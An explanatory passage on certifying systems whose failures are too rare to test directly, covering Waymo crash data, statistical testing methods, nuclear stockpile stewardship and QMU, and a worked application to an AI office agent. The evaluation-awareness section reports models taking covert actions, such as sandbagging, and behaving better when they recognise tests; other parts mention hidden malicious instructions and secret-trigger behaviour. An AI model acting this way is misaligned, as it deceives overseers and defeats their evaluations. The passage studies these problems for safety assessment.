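The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The IIHS compared only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers ignore.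 Only 22 percent of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample there was small. The researchers could not calculate comparable rates for other driverless fleets, whose operators do not have to disclose their mileage.

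This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they operate. It is weaker evidence about how they would perform in a new city or on a new kind of road. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix. Waymo also collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers, so it did not exist when someone first had to decide whether to allow the cars on public roads.

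### Getting more evidence from each test

Most random tests cover tasks where failure is unlikely. Importance sampling tests risky cases more often, then corrects the results for that deliberate selection.

Suppose the invented agent can do serious harm only when an email or web page contains hidden malicious instructions, which happens in one task in 100,000. A million random tests would include about ten such cases. If testers put hidden instructions into every test, each test would provide as much evidence as 100,000 random ones. About 110,000 tests without serious harm would then support the target that otherwise needs 11 billion.

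The saving in tests depends on other tasks being harmless. If ordinary tasks can also lead to serious failures, the 110,000 tests don't measure how often they do. The estimate of one in 100,000 must also be right. If attackers started planting instructions ten times as often, the failure rate would rise tenfold even if the agent stayed the same.

DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a more general version for robots and vehicles in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Its example is a car following another that may brake suddenly. Testers first run some simulations and fit a statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts which combinations of distance and speed end in a collision. They then use the surrogate to choose further tests near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe combinations, where each result is most informative.

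Testers then draw many of their final tests from the dangerous region and the rest from normal driving, in case the surrogate has missed something. They weight each result by how common the situation is in normal driving compared with the tests. If a situation is 50,000 times as common in the tests, a collision there counts as 1/50,000 of a collision. They then use the weighted results to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9 percent.

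DNV reports that the method gave tighter bounds than random testing in simulations of adaptive cruise control and of a drone keeping within a safe height range, but does not say how many tests the method saved. DNV also says that the guarantee depends on a realistic simulator and an accurate description of normal operation.

This approach suits cars and drones because their behaviour usually changes gradually as conditions change. If a car stops safely at 40 and 42 miles an hour, it will probably do so at 41. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software often lacks this continuity, so a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result. Language also has no obvious equivalent of distance and speed. Testers of an office agent can list known dangers, such as hidden instructions or an exposed password, but they can't tell where to look for unknown ones.

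### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach relies on the variation in a language model's answers to the same question. A question may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer even though the first hundred answers were harmless. The information in these small probabilities is lost when testers only count failures.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each question's probability of producing a particular harmful behaviour, then looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they added more questions. Engineers similarly use the highest river levels of the past fifty years to estimate the worst flood in a thousand. The growth was regular enough to forecast behaviours, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many questions as the researchers had tested.

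If that held for the invented agent, testers could use 10 million tasks to forecast what would happen in 10 billion, nearly the size of the full trial. The forecast depends on the rarest failures following the same pattern as the near misses, so it is not an upper bound. A model that misbehaved only after seeing a secret phrase might produce no near misses, and the forecast would then be far too low.

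Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier studied a simpler form of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how likely small models were to produce outputs too rare to appear in random samples. One set of methods searched for inputs that made the output more likely and corrected for the search, as importance sampling does. The other extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without needing to find an input that caused the rare output. Both did better than random sampling, and searching for inputs did best. The models were far simpler than an agent with a browser and access to email, so the work suggests that the problem can be studied but gives less evidence that it can be solved for a commercial system.

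Testers can also combine many cheap simulations with a smaller number of expensive real tests. Scovel of Los Alamos National Laboratory and Steinwart worked out the statistics of this in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* (2010). They split a system's real performance into the performance a simulation predicts and the difference between that prediction and reality. Their main result shows that the share of real tests needed depends on how widely this difference can vary. If it varies a hundredth as much as the predictions do, engineers need only about one real test for every hundred simulated ones.

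For the office agent, simulated tasks would serve as the predictions, and supervised work for real customers would provide the real tests. If the agent behaves almost identically in both, the method greatly reduces the number of real tests needed. If the agent can behave well in every simulation and badly in real use, the difference between simulated and real results may vary as much as the predictions themselves, in which case the method doesn't reduce that number.

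### A statistical certificate for an emergency brake

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a two-stage certificate that combines several of these ideas. A public authority first sets the limit on failures and the range of inputs. A tool called RoMA then takes an image that a neural network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or sensor noise. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the network would give a wrong answer, even if it gave none during the test. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

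Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with an automatic emergency brake that must recognise pedestrians. They set the limit at one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among three causes: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. Each cause's share depends on how often a car is likely to encounter it. The example shows how a regulator could turn a broad safety goal into separate requirements. Levy and Perl give no measured failure rate for any real brake, and they describe the example as a proof of concept that still needs a full trial.

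The target in the example is also far beyond what the method could show in practice. Levy and Perl recommend calculating the number of samples in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for sampling error. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, the formula requires more than 2 billion billion images, while a zero-failure test would need about 4.6 billion. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare.

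Another difficulty is that RoMA estimates the probability of an error per altered image, while the limit is per operating hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour. A certifier would have to know how many of these matter, and whether one mistake is enough to stop the car from braking.

Evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from much less demanding tests. On networks of about 300 artificial neurons, its estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answer, and it took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a language model test with random typing errors, it estimated 94.44 percent robustness when the true figure was 94.61. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a one-in-a-billion limit. The scores in such language tests also often did not follow a bell curve, and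 the formal guarantee does not apply when they don't. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and any input outside the range the authority has approved.

The certificate is more promising for narrow systems with modest targets. For example, a regulator could use it to check that a camera recognises pedestrians in at least 99 percent of cases with ordinary glare, and anyone could repeat the test. The certificate cannot currently support the claim made for the office agent.

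### When the tests differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble a random sample of future use. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that a certifier should therefore specify exactly how to collect a random case from the intended use, then draw fresh cases after training ends. They reject fixed test sets for certification because information about the tests will eventually leak into training. A model may then pass because it has effectively seen the answers.

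Tests can also be too similar. Suppose testers reach a million runs by writing 1,000 scenarios and repeating each one 1,000 times. If the scenario largely determines whether the agent fails, they have only 1,000 independent tests. The upper bound then rises from 3 in a million to 3 in a thousand, which would allow 30,000 failures a day. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario would leave the equivalent of about 10,000 independent tests. Writing new scenarios is slow and expensive, but beyond a certain point, more repetitions add very little.

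Customers' behaviour may also change after the tests. If 1 percent of the agent's work is of a kind that testers never tried, and the agent fails at one in 10,000 of those tasks, it will cause ten failures a day. Perfect results on the other 99 percent would not reveal these failures. Even small differences can matter. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt's format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

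Deliberate attackers do not pick their inputs at random, but a certifier can still measure resistance to attack by changing the unit of exposure to hours of attack effort. If skilled testers attack the agent for 1,000 hours without success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three successes per 1,000 hours of similar effort. If real attackers together spent 1,000 hours a week on the agent, up to three attacks a week could succeed. This bound assumes that the real attackers are no more skilled than the testers and do not learn from one another.

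### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make even a well-chosen sample misleading. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider written rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Covert actions included secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test.

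Part of this improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely, and that a lack of awareness made them more likely. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Further training may therefore make a model's test results less informative, even if nobody intends it to.

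The effect on the zero-failure bound depends on which tests the model recognises, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. Tests for serious misbehaviour often include an unusual temptation, such as an unprotected password beside an obvious reason to use it, which can make them easier to recognise. Perhaps only 1,000 of a million tests give the model a real opportunity to do serious harm. If it recognises all of those, the other 999,000 clean results are no evidence about how it would use such an opportunity in deployment. If it instead recognised a random 20.6 percent of the tests and always behaved well in them, a certifier could discard those, leaving 794,000 tests and raising the upper bound by about a quarter.

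A model might also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its written reasoning, so 20.6 percent may be an underestimate.

Tests can also overstate how often a model causes harm, because a model that believes it is in a simulation might act harmfully on the assumption that nobody will be hurt. This is one reason to be cautious about the rate of supply chain attacks that the AI Security Institute measured for GPT-6 Astra, which may have noticed signs of a simulation. The rate in real use would not necessarily be lower, however, because a model that mistakes a live system for a test may do real harm.

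Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real work, as OpenAI did with its internal coding tasks, and by comparing results from tests the model appeared to recognise with results from tests it did not. If the results differ, the certifier should calculate the upper bound using only the tests the model did not appear to recognise. These will still include any tests the model recognised without mentioning it, and the number of those cannot be calculated.

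## How nuclear weapons are certified without explosive testing

On 23 September 1992, the United States conducted an underground nuclear test in Nevada called Divider. It was the country's 1,030th nuclear test and its last, according to Wallace's *Developing the Annual Assessment* (2018). Since then, the people responsible for American nuclear weapons have had to vouch for them without exploding one. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the testing moratorium depends on a continuing judgment that the weapons can stay safe and effective without explosive tests.

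Three national laboratories do most of the technical work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia is responsible for other components, such as the firing set that triggers the explosive. All three work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the weapons.

### Why explosive tests were never enough

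The weapons have kept changing since the tests ended. Explosives and metals age over decades, and engineers replace parts with new ones that may differ slightly. Nobody has explosively tested any of today's weapons in its present condition.

Explosive tests had never provided statistical proof of reliability. By the rule of three, a laboratory would need about 300 successful tests in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a hundred weapons of a given design would fail. That is more than a quarter of all the nuclear tests the United States has carried out.

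George Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, adds that designers usually had to alter a weapon before testing it, sometimes extensively, and could test it in only one of the many conditions it might meet. They also learned little about why it worked, because instruments outside the weapon could not observe what happened inside. They had to infer the yield, the total energy released, from other measurements. Miller argues that certification always relied on experts' judgment, which they based on calculations, design margins and other experiments as well as the tests. He has a stake in this account because he helped create the programme that replaced testing and became Livermore's director in 2006, but the arithmetic supports it.

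Explosive tests exposed mistakes in new designs. In 1974, Miller joined a team working on the second stage of a bomb called the B77. The design used new concepts that the available design tools could not handle, and it did not perform as expected. Miller then led the team in designing, building and testing a replacement that worked, all in about four months. Designers who cannot test lack this way of finding out that they have gone beyond what they understand.

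In 1993, the Department of Energy set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program on the instructions of the President and Congress. Stewardship provides assurance through continuous surveillance, partial experiments, modelling and periodic expert reassessment instead of full tests. In 1995, President Clinton made the programme a condition of entering a test ban treaty, according to Shalles's *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (2020), written at Los Alamos. Another condition was that the President would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy reported that they could no longer certify high confidence in a weapon critical to deterrence.

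### Evidence from parts, models and old tests

Surveillance starts at the Pantex Plant in Amarillo, Texas, where engineers test at least one weapon of every type each year and inspect its components and material samples, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’*. Inspection is good at revealing slow changes that affect every weapon of a type, but much worse at finding rare defects. If one weapon in a hundred had a bad part and engineers opened only one weapon a year, they would have a 74 percent chance of missing the defect for 30 years.

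The military also flies weapons that are complete except for the nuclear explosive. These flights can show whether the remaining parts survive the journey and operate in the right order. On the ground, a Sandia machine called the superfuge subjects components to acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at the same time. Laura McGill, Sandia's director, told Sandia Lab News that hardware reacts differently to these stresses in combination, so testing each one separately could miss a failure.

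Los Alamos and Livermore have a harder task because they cannot test their part of the weapon as a whole. They can study its materials and some stages of an explosion. Scientists take X-ray images of pits, the weapons' plutonium cores, as conventional explosives crush them. They also run subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers heat and compress small samples to temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion.

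Scientists use different methods to assess ageing depending on the material. Miller explains that they can measure its effects on high explosives directly. They use scaled-down experiments where the physics is the same at a smaller size, and in other cases they compare the internal structure of old and new samples. In each case, they judge whether the change is large enough to threaten the weapon's performance.

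Computer simulations connect these partial results. Supercomputers are now about 10 million times as powerful as they were when testing stopped, so simulations can include physics that earlier designers knew about but had to leave out. A more detailed simulation can still be wrong, so scientists check it against measurements from past explosive tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory starts its assessment each year from a classified library of tens of millions of records, according to its *foundation of stockpile confidence*.

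A simulation's match with old test results is stronger evidence when nobody has adjusted the simulation to produce it. During the testing era, designers often had to adjust their simulations differently for each test, even within one family of weapons. Miller reports that a single simulation can now reproduce test results for broad categories of weapons, often with few adjustments, but he says no single approach can yet reproduce the results of every American test.

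One of the programme's best-known successes also shows how long a serious error in the models can last. From the 1960s, Livermore's simulations of nuclear tests seemed to show the tests violating conservation of energy. The weapons worked, but their designers did not fully understand why. Scientists took about five decades to resolve the discrepancy, through better theory, better simulations and new experiments.

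### Comparing the margin with the uncertainty

To judge from this evidence whether a weapon would work, the laboratories use quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Engineers estimate the margin between the weapon's expected performance and the point at which it would fail, then compare that margin with the uncertainty in it.

A modern nuclear weapon explodes in stages. A first stage, the primary, has to release enough energy to set off a second stage, the secondary. Suppose that the primary of an imaginary warhead must release at least 10 units of energy, and that designers expect it to release 14 at the low end of its normal range. The margin is:

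M = 14 − 10 = 4

Both figures are estimates. The primary may release less than designers expect, and the secondary may need more. Suppose that one standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread, is 0.6 for the energy released and 0.4 for the energy needed. In the simplest version of QMU, engineers add the two:

U = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1

M/U = 4/1 = 4

If both estimates were wrong by one standard deviation in the bad direction, the primary would release 13.4 units and the secondary would need 10.4, leaving 3 units to spare.

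A more cautious laboratory might define uncertainty as two standard deviations, or "two sigma". U and the ratio would then both be 2, although the warhead would be the same. Anyone reading a ratio therefore has to know which definition the laboratory used.

This confusion arose in practice. Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to evaluate QMU. The council's committee compared how the three laboratories had used it in their 2007 assessments. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* reports that Sandia and Livermore defined uncertainty as one sigma and Los Alamos as two.

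Los Alamos and Livermore also disagreed about where failure began. Los Alamos set the primary's minimum at the point where the weapon's total yield would exceed 80 percent, and Livermore chose 90 percent. If the stricter standard raised the imaginary warhead's threshold from 10 to 11, Livermore would calculate a margin of 3 and an uncertainty of 1, for a ratio of 3. Los Alamos would calculate a margin of 4 and an uncertainty of 2, for a ratio of 2. Livermore's result would look better even though its standard was stricter.

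The committee called such inconsistencies unnecessary and confusing, and reviews in 2004 and 2006 had raised similar concerns. By the time of the committee's evaluation, the two design laboratories had set up a joint group to agree on definitions, so the comparison describes practice in 2007, which may have changed since.

The laboratories' different methods of estimating uncertainty were more useful. Los Alamos varied the inputs to a simulation, such as the mass of the pit, and observed how the result changed. Livermore tried to build one model that explained the tests of many primaries, which could also reveal errors in the model. The committee wanted the laboratories to keep using different methods and to compare them in organised exercises, but it had not seen any such comparisons.

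The probability of failure at a ratio of 4 depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors in the example follow a bell curve with a combined standard deviation of 1, the chance that the primary falls short is about 1 in 32,000. If nobody knows the shape of the curve, the chance could be as high as 1 in 17. The gap between these figures comes from rare but very large errors, which are the hardest to learn about from a few experiments.

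### What the National Research Council found

The National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* describes QMU as "a sound and valuable framework" and recommends that the laboratories use it more widely. Designers had long calculated margins, but QMU made them pay more attention to uncertainties. It also helped managers see which uncertainties mattered most and spend money on reducing those.

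QMU also helps engineers track a weapon as it ages. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* gives the example of the bottle that holds a weapon's gas supply. Designers can calculate M/U for gas of different ages to decide when to replace the bottle. The trend in M/U is informative even if the exact ratio is debatable, as long as the laboratory keeps using the same method.

But the committee had serious reservations about the uncertainty figures. Engineers can calculate the effect of an uncertain input only if they know about it and have included it in the model. Some physical processes were missing from the simulations, and there might have been others that nobody had recognised. If an unknown effect reduced the imaginary primary's output by 5 units, the primary would release 9 units instead of the 10 it needed, and the warhead would fail despite its ratio of 4.

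Even the estimates of known uncertainties depend on which inputs the analysts choose to vary. The committee warned that varying more of the uncertain inputs would almost certainly widen the range of results. A laboratory could therefore report a better ratio just by varying fewer of them.

The uncertainties are also hard to combine. Adding 0.6 and 0.4 in the example allows for both estimates to be wrong together, perhaps because scientists have misjudged a property of plutonium that affects both. If the errors are independent, the standard formula is the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 0.72 and raises the ratio from 4 to 5.5 without any change to the warhead. The committee found that the laboratories could not yet correctly combine the uncertainties from all sources. The laboratories also simulated the primary and secondary separately, so the effects of a variation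 in the primary did not carry over to the secondary unless a designer entered them.

At the time, the simulations relied on four adjustable numbers, or "knobs", to represent physical processes that scientists did not understand in detail. Designers set the knobs to match old test results. The committee thought the knobs reflected the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. Miller reports that scientists have since replaced some of them with physics based on data, but most of the details are classified.

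Improving one margin at a time is also risky. The committee had found that the list of performance gates, the conditions a weapon must meet at each stage, was incomplete. A change that increased the margin on yield might weaken one-point safety, which requires that accidentally setting off the conventional explosive at a single point not cause a nuclear explosion. Someone looking only at the yield ratio would miss this loss of safety.

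The committee used a hypothetical example to show why decision-makers also need to know what kind of uncertainty they face. If loose manufacturing makes 10 percent of a type of weapon defective, and the defects are independent, firing two weapons at a target instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 90 to 99 percent. But if the weapons are virtually identical, and scientists are only 90 percent sure of a physical constant on which they all depend, either all of them will work or none will. Firing more of them then leaves the chance of success at 90 percent.

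The committee therefore recommended that laboratories consider reporting a "probability of frequency", which is the probability that a given fraction of the weapons work. For the loosely made weapons, it is nearly certain that 90 percent work. For the identical ones, there is a 90 percent probability that all work and a 10 percent probability that none does. A single reliability figure of 90 percent would not show that the identical weapons could all fail at once.

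QMU cannot replace expert judgment, because someone has to decide which uncertainties to include and how far to trust a simulation in new conditions. Several designers told the committee that this judgment comes from experience, and that fewer people would have it without continued projects and experiments.

### The annual letters

US law requires the directors of the three laboratories and the Commander of US Strategic Command, who is in charge of the nuclear forces, to assess every type of weapon each year. PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* reproduces the text as section 2525 of Title 50 of the US Code. Congress has since moved the requirement to section 6117 of Title 10, according to CustomsMobile's editorial notes. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* shows the same deadlines in the new section.

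Each official reports only on matters they are directly responsible for. The laboratory directors cover safety, reliability and performance. The Commander covers military effectiveness, including whether other weapons could do the job if one type proved deficient. The officials must also disclose anything that hinders an accurate assessment, which gives directors a formal way to report missing data or inadequate equipment.

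Shalles describes how Los Alamos and the government carried out the yearly cycle in 2020:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January | NNSA sends the laboratory director instructions and a schedule |
| February | The director appoints a red team to challenge the assessments |
| March to July | Staff write three major drafts of a report on each weapon, and experts review each draft |
| April to August | Independent Livermore teams present their findings, first to Los Alamos staff and finally to the director |
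| August | The red team submits its written report |
| By 30 September | The director signs the annual letter |
| By 1 December | The Commander of Strategic Command signs a separate letter |
| By 1 February | The Secretaries of Energy and Defense send the letters to the President |
| By 15 March | The President forwards them to Congress |

Two kinds of team challenge the assessments. One is the red team that every laboratory director must have, which includes experts from both of the other laboratories. Its members read the drafts, interview staff and report their objections to the director. The director can reject their advice but is legally required to summarise and discuss their objections in the letter.

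The law allows NNSA to have experts from one design laboratory independently evaluate the other's warheads. These experts must have access to all the surveillance and underground test data, make their own calculations and carry out their own experiments. Livermore had four such teams for Los Alamos weapons, covering the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. The Los Alamos director heard the teams' conclusions in August, but their final written reports arrived in December, more than two months after the director had signed.

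A separate panel of retired civilian and military weapons experts advises the Commander of Strategic Command. It meets each June to review the evidence. The panel's opinion is independent, but it relies on data that the laboratories and the military services present and makes no measurements of its own.

The law is most specific about nuclear tests. Each director and the Commander must decide whether resolving any problem requires an underground test. If so, they must identify the test and explain why nothing else would be adequate. They must also identify tests that would be useful but unnecessary, and judge whether the country is ready to conduct them.

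The two Secretaries may add comments and conclusions but must pass on each letter unchanged. If the President does not forward the letters to Congress by 15 March, the officials who wrote them must brief the congressional defence committees by 30 March. These rules make it harder for political superiors to suppress an unwelcome assessment. The submissions are classified, however, so the public normally learns only what officials choose to disclose.

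Sandia has publicly described its 2025 letter, the first that McGill signed as director. She signed it on 22 September, after three independent teams had conducted their own assessments, and said she was "absolutely confident in the stockpile". In 2026, Admiral Richard Correll, the Commander of Strategic Command, told senators that he supported the latest certification, which covered 2025 to 2026 (Landay, *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*).

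### Certifying a new or changed weapon

McGill and Correll both call the yearly process "certification", as did the official memoranda that established it in the 1990s. The law calls it an "assessment", which is a better description because a director who signs the annual letter is attesting to the current condition of weapons already in service.

Certifying a weapon is a separate decision. The Department of Defense first specifies how the weapon must perform and what conditions it must survive between storage and its target, and the laboratories must show that the design meets those requirements. The annual reports refer to this original certification and record any later exceptions or changes to it. Shalles notes that the reports summarise work done for other purposes, and that laboratory staff perform no new experiments or calculations specifically for them.

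A changed weapon needs new evidence because its designers cannot rely entirely on the record of the old one. Most work since 1992 has extended the lives of designs that the United States had already tested. Miller says the laboratories are just beginning to consider designs that are similar to tested weapons in size, weight and yield but differ in detail from all of them.

When the government was planning a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a National Research Council committee concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without nuclear tests if it was sufficiently "close" to tested designs. They would also need a more mature form of QMU, broader peer review and more experiments. Congress repealed the law concerning that warhead programme in 2009, according to GovInfo.

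The closeness of a new warhead design to tested ones is difficult to measure. Two warheads may have the same size and yield but differ in a small feature that affects how the primary works. The committee asked the laboratories to look for ways to quantify closeness and to justify in detail any use of old tests to support a new design. It also found that scientists had no clear method for estimating how accurate a simulation would be for an experiment nobody had done. Designers make this kind of estimate when they rely on old test data for a new weapon.

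### Whether the process is political

Mark Schneider, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy and a former Defense Department official, attacked the whole system in September 2025, claiming that American weapons were becoming less reliable after more than 30 years without explosive tests. In passages that Miller quotes, Schneider called certification "a quasi-political exercise" and wrote that vested interests had developed at the laboratories.

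Schneider argued on technical grounds that engineers put almost nothing into service without testing the finished product. He said stewardship is, in most cases, like putting a new aircraft into service without ever having flown it. The comparison is weak for old weapons with replacement parts, because the United States tested the original designs, but it becomes stronger as new designs differ more from the tested ones.

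Miller published his reply that November. On the technical question, he argued that scientists now understand the weapons better than they did when they could explode them. They have far better simulations and materials data, and they increase the margins against failure when they can. He had held the opposite view in March 1992, when he told Congress that the laboratories were not ready for much stricter limits on testing. His change of mind carries some weight, but he spent much of his later career building the alternative to explosive testing.

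His answer to the political charge is less complete. He describes the independent teams, which in his experience questioned every assumption intensely. But he agrees that the assessments are not proof and that confidence depends on the credibility of the experts and the integrity of the process. Outsiders who doubt the experts have little else to examine, because most of the evidence is secret.

Goodman and Mallin report in *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* that the directors have given their assurance every year since 1996. That record would look the same whether the weapons were sound or no director had been willing to report a problem. The directors also lead institutions that receive large budgets for stewardship, and each appoints the red team that challenges his or her own laboratory. But weapons experts from a rival laboratory have the data and skills to find a mistake, and the Commander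 who depends on the weapons has no obvious reason to protect a laboratory's budget.

Recent events offer limited evidence about the charge. President Trump ordered the resumption of nuclear testing in October 2025, so officials who wanted to please him had a reason to find tests necessary. Correll and Energy Secretary Chris Wright nevertheless said in 2026 that tests were unnecessary. This suggests that the technical finding does not simply follow the President's wishes. It is weaker evidence about whether the laboratories favour stewardship because it funds their work.

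Schneider and Miller also disagree about cost. Schneider claimed that one year's operating budget for the National Ignition Facility would pay for enough testing to assure the stockpile. Miller puts that budget at about $400 million. The United States spent $548 million on nuclear testing in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money. That is four times the facility's annual budget and about half of what NNSA now spends on all research, testing and engineering. Schneider's estimate holds only if assuring the stockpile would take far fewer tests than the country carried out in 1985.

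A small number of tests might reveal a serious fault, but they could not measure reliability. If a laboratory exploded three weapons of one type and all three worked, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would still be 63 percent. Miller also worries that a few successful demonstrations would make designers overconfident, and he already regards overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories. He thinks only an extensive test programme with difficult new designs and real failures would correct it, but he considers such a programme neither necessary nor worth the cost.

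The best evidence in Schneider (2026), *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, comes from people who once ran the laboratories. Schneider quotes Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia, who recalled that in 1995 the laboratories had asked for permission to conduct tests below one kiloton to check whether a weapon's first stage, the primary, was working. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reported the same year that tests of up to 500 tons would let scientists study the ignition of the gas that boosts the primary's yield. Such tests would provide information about the nuclear process itself, which stewardship can only reconstruct.

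Experts disagree about whether that information is still worth having after 30 years of other research. Goodman and Mallin report that Jill Hruby, who led both Sandia and NNSA, accepts that very low-yield tests would add some information but considers them unnecessary for stewardship. Miller sensibly suggests examining the disagreement through an extensive external review with access to the classified data. The most recent such review he could cite dates from 1999.

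### Whether the United States will test again

Trump's order of 30 October 2025 called for testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but its meaning was unclear. Wright said soon afterwards that the planned tests would involve the other parts of a weapon and would not be nuclear explosions. In February 2026, however, the State Department's Thomas DiNanno linked the order to secret nuclear tests by Russia and China. He alleged that China had carried out one on 22 June 2020. Both countries deny the allegations, and some experts dispute them.

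DiNanno later told senators that the administration was still deciding how to carry out the order, and he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions. Wright said on 13 May 2026 that explosive testing was unnecessary. ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026) reported that he and the head of NNSA acknowledged that the President could still choose it. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reported that Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, has since defended preparations to resume explosive tests as a response to China.

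On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026) announced an underground explosion at its Nevada site. The blast used only chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests elsewhere.

Much of the current case for testing therefore has little to do with whether American weapons work. Schneider's 2026 article argues for testing mainly on the grounds that Russia and China may be gaining from secret tests. Opponents such as Goodman and Mallin answer that both countries would learn more than the United States from a general return to testing, because they have conducted fewer tests. The laboratory directors' letters address whether a test is technically necessary, but a President can order one for other reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes that Congress ensure that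 any new explosive test has a technical rather than political justification.

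## Applying stewardship methods to an AI system

Nuclear weapons laboratories certify weapons they cannot fully test, so their methods look promising for AI. A search found no published proposals to apply stockpile stewardship or QMU to AI systems. The worked example of the invented office agent is therefore an attempt to apply these methods, not an established use of them.

Some published work comes close. *Safe AI* (2022) recommends a safety case built around managing uncertainty. It points to engineering methods, similar to QMU, for certifying that a measured quantity will stay below a safety threshold with high probability. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* describes a project that assesses machine learning predictions with the laboratory's existing procedure for checking models and estimating their uncertainty. But those predictions support weapons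 work, and the project does not deal with agents that act for customers.

Other comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how countries could check compliance with rules on training large models. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws lessons from arms control and from inspections of civilian nuclear programmes. Such checks show whether a government has kept a promise, but not whether a warhead or a model will behave as its owner expects.

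### Measuring the distance to a dangerous ability

QMU compares the margin, which is the distance to a failure threshold, with the uncertainty in that distance. For AI, the threshold could be the test score at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a test measures how well a model can break into computer networks, and experts judge that a model scoring 50 out of 100 could take over a typical company's network without help. The office agent's model scores 35, and its developer states an uncertainty of 10:

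M = 50 − 35 = 15

M/U = 15/10 = 1.5

The calculation is the same as for a weapon, except that the model has to stay below its threshold instead of above it. If the ratio of margin to uncertainty is above 1, the model would still be under the threshold even if its score were wrong by the full stated uncertainty.

Then an outside researcher finds better instructions for the model, perhaps telling it to write a plan and check each step. The same model now scores 47, which leaves a margin of 3 and a ratio of 0.3. Its score rose by 12 points, so the developer's uncertainty of 10 was too small.

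The developer may have calculated that 10 quite correctly. If the test has 100 tasks and the model completes 35, the standard error is:

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.048, or 4.8 points

Two standard errors, about 10 points, account for luck in the choice of tasks but not for the skill of the person writing the instructions. A bigger test would have made the ratio more misleading. With 10,000 tasks, the uncertainty would fall to about 1 point and the ratio would rise to nearly 16, but the better instructions would still add 12 points.

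The threshold is uncertain too, because a test score is only a rough guide to what a model could do to a real company. Suppose experts think the danger could begin anywhere between 42 and 58. The table shows how the original ratio falls as the developer includes more sources of uncertainty.

| What the uncertainty covers | Uncertainty | Ratio at a score of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 10 | 1.5 |
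| Choice of tasks and better instructions | 22 | 0.7 |
| Both of these and doubt about the threshold | 30 | 0.5 |

Adding the uncertainties assumes that the errors could all occur together. If they are independent, the total is about 17.5 and the ratio is 0.85, which is still below 1.

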